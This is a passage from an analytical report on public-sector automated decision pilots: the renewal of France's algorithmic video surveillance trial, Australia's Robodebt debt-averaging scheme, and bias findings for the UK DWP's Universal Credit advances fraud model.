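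The software was fairly good at recognising overcrowding, but dense crowds form at exits and ticket machines, where staff are usually present anyway. No case required an intervention. Operators had set high thresholds to limit alerts, which probably made the error rate look better. They did the same for crowd movements. During the Olympics, RATP got no crowd-movement alerts and SNCF reported only two, too few to tell whether the function worked.

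Transport operators had the highest hopes for abandoned-object detection, because SNCF has to cordon off about 14,000 such objects a year. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts, of which 168 were false, mostly because of station furniture, puddles and reflections. Another 81 correctly detected objects such as cleaning equipment, but SNCF considered only the remaining 21 relevant. The software also sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects.

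Only Cannes tried weapon detection. At the film festival, the system raised false alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some guns that police officers carried close to the body. It improved at the Christmas market, after the city chose lower cameras and adjusted the settings. The only alert in Cannes that sent officers to the scene was for a blunt katana won at the funfair.

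Fire and fall detection failed. The software flagged car lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset as fires. In Cannes it flagged the pavement as a person lying on the ground, and the Paris police abandoned fall detection after the first tests.

The committee described the software's practical value as limited but real. One police operator told it that the technology was perhaps the future, but not the present. The committee considered the number of interventions that depended on the software extremely low for the money and equipment involved: one for the Paris police, seven for SNCF and a few for RATP. This was partly because Paris had so many police officers, soldiers and volunteers during the Olympics that a camera often added nothing. The one police intervention took place at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software monitored a large area without permanent patrols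 and officers on bicycles could respond.

These findings deserve some trust because the users had little reason to understate their results. The committee had an independent chair, but its members included police and transport representatives as well as four members of Parliament and outside experts, and everyone approved the technical findings. The committee could not establish how much the software had missed. Finding out would have required people to watch the same video or stage incidents, and operators rarely did either, although the committee asked them to. The committee also had only about nine months, and nearly all its evidence concerned one supplier, Wintics.

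### An alarm every thirty seconds

During the 13 days of the Cannes festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms, or about one every 30 seconds, day and night. One municipal police officer was on duty at a time. Nearly a third of the alarms got no response. Officers dealt with the other 25,639, none of which required anyone to go to the scene.

Human review tends to weaken as a system grows and the workload increases, but here the problem appeared in the first test, with 17 cameras. The way the law had set up the review limited the harm. The software could not fine or detain anyone, so an alarm that nobody examined had no consequences for the people in the picture. The thousands of false alarms could only waste the officer's time or hide a real emergency.

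Cannes later raised the thresholds, and officers said the alarms had become manageable. The committee also repeated a warning from the national human rights commission that people tend to follow a computer's recommendations, so operators may carry out the system's suggestions instead of checking them. The small number of interventions suggests that operators mostly did not do this. They had little trouble dismissing alerts that were so often irrelevant, but they might find it harder with a more accurate system.

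### Two renewals and a failed attempt

The order of events matters for judging what the end date and the evaluation each contributed.

- **25 September 2024.** Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, told a parliamentary committee that he strongly favoured renewal and would push for it.
- **January 2025.** The evaluation report appeared, slightly after its legal deadline.
- **31 March 2025.** The legal authority for the pilot ended.
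- **24 April 2025.** The Conseil constitutionnel struck down a first extension, which Parliament had attached to a bill on transport safety. As La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, noted in a later case, the court found that the extension had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill.
- **December 2025.** The lower house, the Assemblée nationale, debated article 35 of the bill on the 2030 Winter Games, which would revive the pilot until 31 December 2027. It rejected several attempts to delete or shorten the extension.
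- **20 May 2026.** The upper house debated an article on the "prolongation and widening" of the pilot, as the record of the Sénat (2026) shows. It belonged to a public order bill known as RIPOST.
- **Summer 2026.** The Conseil constitutionnel upheld nearly all of the RIPOST law.

La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the Winter Games law renewed the pilot until 2027, as article 35 of the bill had proposed, and that article 50 of the RIPOST law then extended it to 2030. Nuñez, who was interior minister by then, put forward the RIPOST bill.

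### The case for more time

Supporters of renewal cited the pilot's inconclusive results. A Sénat report found them too limited and patchy to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it. It added that all the users had welcomed the technology, and that the evaluation committee had found no violation of civil liberties in the technology's design or use. In the Assemblée nationale's law committee, the member responsible for the Winter Games bill argued that operators had had too little time to prepare in 2024 and that France would repeat the mistake if it did not start early. The member also said that an experiment should not go on for ever.

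The argument for more time has some merit, since operators had about four months for their first tests before the Olympics and all of them got better results with practice. But if poor evidence is a reason to continue, an operator can run a short test, measure little and qualify for another. More time would have been easier to defend if Parliament had also required the missing measurements, such as staged incidents to see what the software fails to detect, or a comparison of several suppliers.

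Opponents came from several parties. Molac and Huwart (2025), in *Amendement n° CL22*, argued that the technology was unproven and that renewal would normalize mass surveillance and open the way to facial recognition. In a written question to the government, *Prolonger l'expérimentation de la VSA est inefficace et liberticide !*, the left-wing deputy Lahmar cited a parliamentary review that credited the security of the Games mainly to the huge number of people on the ground. He also warned that people who know they are constantly watched may censor themselves. The committee had looked for such an effect on people's movements and found no sign of one, but the pilot was short and limited to particular events.

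Others objected to the dates, because the Winter Games take place in February 2030, more than two years after the renewal in article 35 would end. Regol, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Amendement n° 69* to allow the software only from September 2029 to March 2030. On the far right, Guitton, Bordes and colleagues proposed in *Amendement n° CL44* to confine it to 17 days in February 2030, and said that the subject deserved its own bill. The Assemblée rejected both amendments. Defenders answered that operators need to rehearse, which justifies some use before the Games but not clearly years of it.

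### Which conditions are still in force

The ban on facial recognition seems to have survived. The committee found that operators had respected it, and La Quadrature du Net's account of the new rules does not mention its removal, which the group would have had good reason to report. The requirement for a human decision also seems to remain.

In 2024 a town could let only municipal police officers see the alerts, and Cannes complained that it could not give the work to the civilian staff who normally watch its cameras. Lahmar reported that a committee of the Sénat had voted to give local public employees access. This change may well allow more time for each alert, but the evaluation committee had warned that watching these screens is police work, since it can lead to the use of force.

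The limit to events has weakened more than any other condition. According to La Quadrature du Net, operators may now also use the software around buildings and public places where there is a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. A prefect can authorise this use for three months at a time and renew it for as long as the threat lasts. A minister will draw up the list of places, which was still unknown in September 2026.

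This limit had constrained the police in practice. During the Olympics a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights running. Before they knew the cause, the police considered using the software to find out when the damage happened. The law did not clearly allow this, and the paperwork would have taken too long, so an officer went through ordinary camera footage instead and identified the animal.

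The committee found that the software worked better when operators had weeks to adjust it, and that it was most useful where few staff were present, which is often not the case at a big event. Those findings support part of the widening, namely longer authorisations at a few places, mainly to detect intrusions. They do not support looking for fires or falls, yet according to *Amendement n° 78* (K/Bidi, Faucillon and colleagues, 2025), article 35 revived the experiment on the same terms. No one showed that the software had made the public safer. On balance, the widening is erosion, though a narrower version could have been a justified relaxation.

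RATP staff had already asked the committee for permanent authorisation in some areas and for software that could detect fights or follow individuals without biometrics. SNCF operators wanted to search for people automatically in real time. So far Parliament has granted only something close to the permanent authorisation. It has also refused, for now, to legalise similar software in supermarkets, although La Quadrature du Net says many shops use it anyway.

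The evaluation commitment was honoured once. The report was thorough and public, but the committee settled what it would measure only on 25 July 2024, three months after the first operational use, and the law did not define what result would count as failure. It is unclear whether there will be a second report. Article 35 mentioned 30 September 2027, three months before its new end date, presumably as the deadline for one. Parliament extended the pilot to 2030 without waiting for that report. The Sénat was debating that extension little more than five months after the Assemblée debated the previous one, so there can have been hardly any new evidence. La Quadrature du Net did not know in September whether the committee would continue.

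### What the end date achieved

The sunset clause worked as a legal device. When the first extension failed, operators had no authority to use the software, and they still lacked it more than seven months later, when the Assemblée took up article 35. Stopping required neither an official's decision nor proof of harm. Supporters of the software had to win a majority in a bill to which the subject was relevant. That gave opponents a debate and a series of recorded votes, which Londoners never had on the Met's rules.

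But the clause could only force Parliament to vote, not to wait for good evidence or follow it. The head of the Paris police had backed renewal before the evaluation appeared, and afterwards each side quoted the parts that supported its position. The committee had said that whether to end the system, extend it or make it permanent was a political decision outside its role. Its report probably influenced the arguments more than the outcome.

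The second renewal also shows how an end date can become a weaker safeguard. Parliament moved it from 2027 to 2030 well over a year in advance, so this time there was no gap or pressure from an approaching deadline. According to Assemblée nationale records, deputies of the left-wing party La France insoumise had predicted this, arguing that the government was preparing to make the system permanent. The system is still formally an experiment, and its supporters will need another vote in 2030. By then operators may have relied on it for several years, which would make it much harder to switch off than it was in March 2025.

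## Robodebt in Australia: debt notices without a caseworker's check

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits, used fixed rules rather than machine learning. Its software compared two sets of records, did simple arithmetic and, if nobody objected, billed people for the result. The case is relevant to AI pilots because the government began with a pilot, then extended the scheme to hundreds of thousands of people while removing most of the staff who used to check each debt. An agency can do the same with any software, including the machine-learning welfare models in Britain and Amsterdam.

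The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and collected debts, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and law behind them. Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The Commission could compel people to testify, and the government gave it more than 958,000 documents, so the record of who knew what is unusually full.

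### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services (DHS) divided that amount evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then earns nothing for the next 13 while on benefit. She reports all of this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year, and the software spreads the money over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She seems to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefit.

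Suppose, as a simplified version of the benefit rules, that she can earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit is reduced, and then loses 50 cents of it for each extra dollar she earns. The software would calculate that DHS had overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though she owes nothing. DHS also charged a 10% penalty on many debts, which would bring the total to A$6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. In 2014 DHS compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. That percentage doesn't show how large the differences were, but it was a clear warning, and DHS had it before the pilot began.

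### From caseworkers to an online form

Before 2015, DHS reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a compliance officer then read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay information. Staff seldom used averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed that the result matched their real pay.

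This left hundreds of thousands of discrepancies that nobody had examined, and DHS came to see them as uncollected money. The new scheme would cover 866,857 of them from three financial years. At the old pace, that would have taken about 43 years, so the plan only made sense if staff did much less work on each case. (The Commission thought that the reasoning was wrong anyway. A discrepancy need not mean an overpayment, and the 20,000 cases that staff had already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money.)

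| Stage | Number of reviews | Who contacted employers | Who checked the figures | Who had to prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | About 20,000 a year | DHS staff, when necessary | A compliance officer | DHS |
| Pilot and manual programme, from 2015 | 2,600 people in the pilot, more in the programme | The recipient, if anyone | Staff, who relied on tax data if nobody replied | The recipient |
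| Online system, from July 2016 | 220,439 before 2017 | The recipient, if anyone | Mainly the recipient, online | The recipient |
| Later versions, 2017 to 2019 | 928,751 | Usually the recipient | The recipient, with a staff step before averaging | The recipient |

At the start of Robodebt, the Department of Human Services (DHS) began treating the tax office's income figure as correct unless the recipient could show otherwise. It never reversed this change. The work in question might have been done five years earlier, but the DHS website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

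### A pilot after the decision

Cabinet's spending committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. In the May budget, the government expected A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, most of it from this scheme. DHS ran the pilot in May and June, and the scheme was due to start on 1 July. The government had already made its decision and budgeted for it, so the pilot's results could hardly have influenced it. Jowell had complained about this kind of "pilot" in Britain.

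The pilot tested a manual version of the process while DHS was still building the online system. It covered 1,000 people and then another 1,600. About 60% of them did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, a far higher share than assumed in the budget.

This result was valuable because DHS averaged the income of people who did not reply. The Commission called the pilot's findings "alarming" in a passage of its report reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If the findings held at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews, or about 520,000, would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

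The pilot did not establish whether the debts were correct. DHS could have checked a few hundred cases in which people had not replied by asking their employers for pay records, as its officers had done for years. It also did no user testing of the screens recipients would see online, and planned none until 2017, after the national launch. It did not consult welfare groups about how the scheme might affect people.

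Staff drafted a report on the pilot for the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, but according to a November 2015 email, it would not go to her. The Commission considered two explanations: she had heard the results and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff were afraid to give her bad news. Managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. DHS launched the online system without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual programme.

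### What ministers heard about the law

The Department of Social Services (DSS) had identified the legal problem before the pilot. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and in late 2014 the department's lawyers advised that debts calculated from averaged income might not be consistent with it. In January 2015 a DSS official sent an email strongly advising against the plan. The head of DSS later told the Royal Commission that this was excellent advice.

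In February a briefing told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, that the plan would need new legislation. He approved further work on the plan and the legal changes. By 3 March the draft for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. The plan was the same, but DHS had removed the references to averaging, and the final version said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

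The Commission found that this document was likely to mislead ministers who did not know its history. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The Commission rejected as untrue Morrison's claim that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. It thought a new law would have met strong opposition, since Parliament would have had to change people's past entitlements years later.

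The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, by intentionally misleading DSS officials during work on the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. The anti-corruption commission referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

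### Twenty thousand letters a week

DHS released the online system to a limited group in July 2016. The last part of that release involved about 1,000 people. In September DHS began sending letters to 20,000 people a week, as many as its officers had once reviewed in a year.

DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Some recipients logged on and correctly confirmed their yearly income total, without any warning that DHS would then average it. Because of software faults, the system also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms.

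By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process. The pilot had suggested the figure would be about 60%. A whistleblower said at the time that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided.

DHS reported that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics took this to mean that the other 20% were errors, which DHS denied. Neither figure measured accuracy, because a letter that led to no debt may have been a reasonable query that the recipient answered satisfactorily, and the 80% included people whose debts existed only because of income averaging.

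### Staff returned and averaging continued

In early 2017, after weeks of bad press, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, changed the system. DHS renamed it and required a member of staff to take a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. Until August, DHS also suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but not finished the process. So many people needed help that the government gave up on an almost fully online system, and in 2018 DHS brought in agency workers to talk to them.

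These changes probably helped some people. Under the 2017 version, about 48% of people who received a letter ended up with no debt, compared with about 20% in late 2016. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the manual step may not explain the whole increase.

But DHS still used averaging in 52% to 66% of its debt calculations between mid-2017 and the end of the scheme, and recipients still had to disprove the tax data. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about four-fifths of the 1.15 million online reviews belonged to the later versions. Most people therefore entered the scheme after its faults were public and staff had returned.

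### Why outside checks took three years

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. DSS obtained a new opinion from one of its lawyers, which said that DHS could use averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. DSS first withheld the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, DSS sent it but falsely claimed that DHS had since adjusted the plan.

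The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 described many technical problems but accepted that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report in response to almost every critic. An outside review that relies on the agency's own account can make a bad system easier to defend.

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to federal decisions, cancelled several debts because averaging could not prove what someone had earned. DHS corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn that the argument had worked. In August 2018 a law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. DSS paid the bill but never had the opinion finalised, and did not act on it.

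Two court cases in 2019 forced the government to address whether averaged income could prove a debt. When a recipient named Masterton sued, DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. The Solicitor-General replied in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. In November the government stopped raising debts solely on averages and settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, with a court declaration to the same effect. The scheme closed in June 2020.

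### Lost checks and an unlawful rule

The loss of staff checks and the unlawful use of averaging were separate faults, and fixing one would not have fixed the other.

Until 2015, an officer who found a discrepancy had to look for evidence before raising a debt. The pilot dropped the most important part of that safeguard by letting staff bill someone on tax data that no employer had confirmed. The online system then removed most of the staff from the process. DHS had no evidence that the checks were unnecessary, and its 2014 comparison suggested that they were badly needed, so removing them eroded the safeguard. The erosion began in the pilot and went much further in the expansion.

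The rule that allowed debts to rest on averaging alone was unlawful from the first day, whether it produced one debt or 400,000. Adding staff could not make it lawful, as the years after 2017 showed, because employees had to apply the rule and could not correct it. The officers in 2014 had been a real safeguard because they could demand records from employers, which made averaging mostly unnecessary.

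Expanding the scheme increased the harm. If DHS had stopped after the pilot, the people at risk of an averaged debt would have been mainly the 60% who did not respond, about 1,560 people. Stopping would have required someone to ask how accurate the debts were and to seek legal advice. A pilot can measure response rates and errors, but it cannot show that a scheme needs a new law.

### Debts, refunds and settlements

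The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) put the unlawful debts at a minimum of A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people, sometimes through private debt collectors. In May 2020 it announced that it would refund the money and cancel the remaining debts.

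The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It knew of a third death that appeared to result from the scheme and was confident there had been others. Some recipients probably did owe money, but DHS could not clearly tell them how much or why.

The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million on top of the refunds. SBS News reported that about 45% of compensation recipients got less than A$100. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence about what officials and ministers had known. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) set the first settlement aside and approved a new one. The new settlement adds A$548.5 million, including legal costs, and brings the total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

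The scheme also missed its savings target. The government had budgeted for A$4.77 billion, but the Commission estimated that the scheme had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind down, a net loss of A$565 million even before the second settlement.

### The recommendations on automated decisions

The Commission made 57 recommendations by its own count, or 56 by the government's, which treated the last as a closing observation. Two of them deal specifically with automated decisions:

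- The government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. People should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms.
- The government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and ease of use.

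Both ask the government only to "consider" reform. In November 2023 the government went somewhat further, accepting all 56 recommendations at least in principle and committing to a legal framework for automated decisions.

Three years later, neither of the two reforms appears to be in place. In July 2026 the government was still starting work on federal rules, led by the Attorney-General (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (Wright, 2026, *No more Robodebt*). OPAX's tracking page for the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), recorded no vote on it that month.

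The government has done more to address the concealment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. For example, the Royal Commission had proposed that when a plan goes to Cabinet, any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation should go with it. If that rule had applied in 2015, ministers would probably have seen the advice against averaging before approving its use.

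In *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*, the opposition Greens say that other promises remain unmet, including a six-year limit on recovering old debts, which would have shortened the period for which people had to find payslips. The party also says that the government had to introduce a law to retrospectively legalise the collection of more than A$4 billion in other welfare debts.

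The targeted compliance framework, a different automated system, is a current test of how far habits have changed since robodebt. It penalises people on benefits who do not meet their obligations. The government began suspending its harshest penalties more than two years ago because of software errors and failures to follow the law. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that those penalties would resume in late October 2026. The employment department said it was making the necessary software changes and improving staff training. Welfare advocates replied that it had not shown that the unlawful decisions would stop.

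## Universal Credit advances in the United Kingdom: a fraud model in national use

Since May 2022, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to choose which requests for an early benefit payment its staff should check for fraud. The model cannot bill anyone, unlike Australia's robodebt software. DWP promised that a caseworker would decide on every request the model flags, and it seems to have kept that promise. It was much slower to publish figures on who gets flagged, and those figures point to a problem that caseworkers can't fix.

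### From request to decision

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants wait five weeks for their first payment, which critics dislike (Institute for Government, 2026). People who cannot wait can ask for an advance of up to the amount of that payment. DWP charges no interest and recovers the money from later payments over up to 24 months, according to a minister's answer to *House of Commons written question 27326* (UK Parliament, 2026). In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

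*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 transparency record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes how DWP checks requests for advances for fraud. DWP trained the model on past requests and their outcomes. The model uses the data in a new claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If that probability is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment while a caseworker looks at the evidence and approves or refuses the request. A claimant who is refused an advance can appeal or ask again, and may still get Universal Credit.

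DWP does not tell caseworkers the risk score, or even that the model selected the case, and it mixes in some requests that the model rated as low risk. This is a sensible precaution because caseworkers can't simply defer to a score they haven't seen.

DWP used to require every claimant to attend an appointment to verify their circumstances before it paid an advance. Most claimants now face fewer checks, which is a point in the model's favour.

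### A trial that became public late

The public learned of the trial from DWP's accounts for 2021–22, published in July 2022. According to *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, the accounts said that DWP had been trialling the model and expected soon to use it to stop payments before they were made. The charity believed this was the first confirmation that DWP used machine learning to detect fraud. But the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, dates the model's use to May 2022 in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Wider use had therefore probably begun before anyone outside government could comment on the trial.

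The change was easy to miss even afterwards. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2023) records that in May 2023 an MP asked whether DWP had assessed how its "trials" of machine learning on advances affected equality, though by then the model had been in use for a year. DWP does not seem to have published an evaluation of the trial, or said what result would have stopped it.

### How much fraud the model stops

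DWP says the model has helped to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. But in a letter to MPs in December 2025, it put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff refused. It credited its wider improvements with preventing much more fraud. The National Audit Office found that DWP had no estimate of what the model cost to build and run.

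The wider figures are also weak evidence of the model's effect. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the NAO once put potential losses at £100 million a year. DWP's estimate was £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22, and up to £60 million for 2024–25. The drop from the NAO's figure came before the model went into national use, and DWP's two ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen since then.

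DWP also reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. That can still leave most of the flagged people innocent. If 3% of all requests were fraudulent, about 9% of flagged requests would be, and the other 91% would come from people who had done nothing wrong. DWP's published analysis gives ratios, so the real share is unknown. (The example assumes that the random sample mirrors all requests. DWP's description is ambiguous, but if half the sample had consisted of flagged requests, the ratio could hardly have exceeded two.)

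### The promise to report on fairness

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, recommended that DWP report every year on how its data analytics affected vulnerable people and groups protected by equality law. DWP was already checking for such effects, though these checks were separate from what it told Parliament. At one stage it ran a fairness analysis every week, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

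DWP analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 but withheld the results because it thought publishing them would make the model less effective against fraud. In its annual report that July, DWP said only that the results raised no "immediate concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* called this "weak compliance" with the committee's recommendation.

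The charity then obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. These disparities don't prove discrimination, because fraud may be more common in some kinds of claim than in others, but the annual report did not reveal that they existed.

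In January 2025 the committee said it was still concerned and asked DWP to share the 2024 results. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reported that DWP had committed to publishing analysis of bias. DWP privately briefed committee members on the 2024 results in June and published its first detailed analysis in July, more than three years after national use began.

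DWP has become more open about the model, but only partly. The government made transparency records mandatory for departments in February 2024, and DWP published this model's record 22 months later. It withheld the entries on how often it uses the model and what data the model was trained on. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, DWP also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a fraudster who knew which details raised the score could change them, but knowing how many people the model flags each year seems less likely to help a fraudster.

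MPs still struggle to get figures. In October 2026 one asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave none of the figures and replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement may be literally true, because the advances model refers requests for review rather than investigation.

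### Who gets flagged

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how likely the model was to refer a request to a caseworker, and how likely the caseworker was to refuse a referred request. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
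|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

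The results for older people are the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, yet its referrals of the older group were much less likely to be correct. Older people therefore had at least 2.8 times as many mistaken referrals per request. The figure of 49 for the over-66s is less important than it looks, because they made only 0.1% of requests and qualify in unusual ways, such as through a partner.

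DWP regards a result as good if the two ratios are consistent, and in practice it checks whether they point in the same direction. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1, even though the model referred them almost as often as single people and those referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. That accuracy ratio is nearly as bad as the one for the over-66s. People who reported an illness also pass, although their referrals were correct only about half as often as other people's. If referrals should track fraud, as DWP says, the size of the gap matters as well as its direction.

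The results for non-UK nationals are harder to interpret. Their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals. This might happen if the model applied the same standard to everyone and fraudulent requests more often gave a non-UK nationality. (DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so this would be weak evidence about real foreign nationals.) It could also happen if the model applied more scrutiny to one group.

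In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified evidence from DWP satisfied the watchdog that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. This rules out the most direct kind of bias. However, a model can treat groups differently without data on who belongs to them if other details in the claim are more common in one group, so the published gap in referrals still needs an explanation.

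Of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, DWP could test only age. Too few of the people flagged had answered its optional questions about the others, so the analysis does not cover race or sex. Data on illness and couples cannot stand in for data on disability and marriage, because people who report an illness may not be disabled in law and couples may not be married.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" and kept using the model. It said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, then repeat the analysis. In July 2026 the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September. It remains unclear whether retraining has reduced the disparities.

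### Why caseworkers cannot correct the selection

DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard". Caseworkers do protect people from one serious harm, because they can approve a legitimate request that the model has flagged. They cannot undo the delay or give back the time the claimant spent finding extra evidence. The median delay for flagged requests that staff approved was one day. That is short, but even a day matters to someone with no money for food, and the median does not show how long the longest waits were.

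The larger problem is that caseworkers see mostly what the model sends them. Take two invented groups with exactly the same amount of fraud, and suppose that the caseworkers never make a mistake:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent requests | 200 | 200 |
| Requests flagged | 1,000 | 200 |
| Fraud caught | 100 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests delayed | 900 | 180 |
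| Fraud among requests not flagged | 100 of 9,000 (1.1%) | 180 of 9,800 (1.8%) |

The outcome is unfair even though every decision is right, because honest people in group A face five times as many delays while most of the fraud in group B goes through. DWP's two ratios would be 5 for referrals and 1 for correct referrals, similar to the pattern for non-UK nationals. We cannot tell from those ratios whether a group commits more fraud or just gets more attention.

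Retraining could make this worse. DWP feeds the results of reviews back into the model, and in this example they would contain five times as many frauds from group A as from group B. Training on those results alone would reinforce the model's concentration on group A.

To find out, DWP would need to check a random sample of requests that the model did not flag and compare the fraud rates by group, as the last row of the table shows. It would need about 4,300 checks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the example. That is a lot of work, but feasible for a department that pays 1.4 million advances a year.

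DWP already sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk, but it has published only an overall comparison based on that sample, not results by group. The sample may also be too small, since, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), DWP has told MPs that it has no formal random enquiry programme to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent.

Even these checks would rely on caseworkers judging everyone by the same standard. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect foreign nationals, for example, their refusals would make the model look more accurate than it was. A second caseworker could review a sample of both refusals and approvals without knowing the first decision, and DWP could publish the number of successful appeals by group. The department would also have to collect better equality data, at least for the people in the sample.

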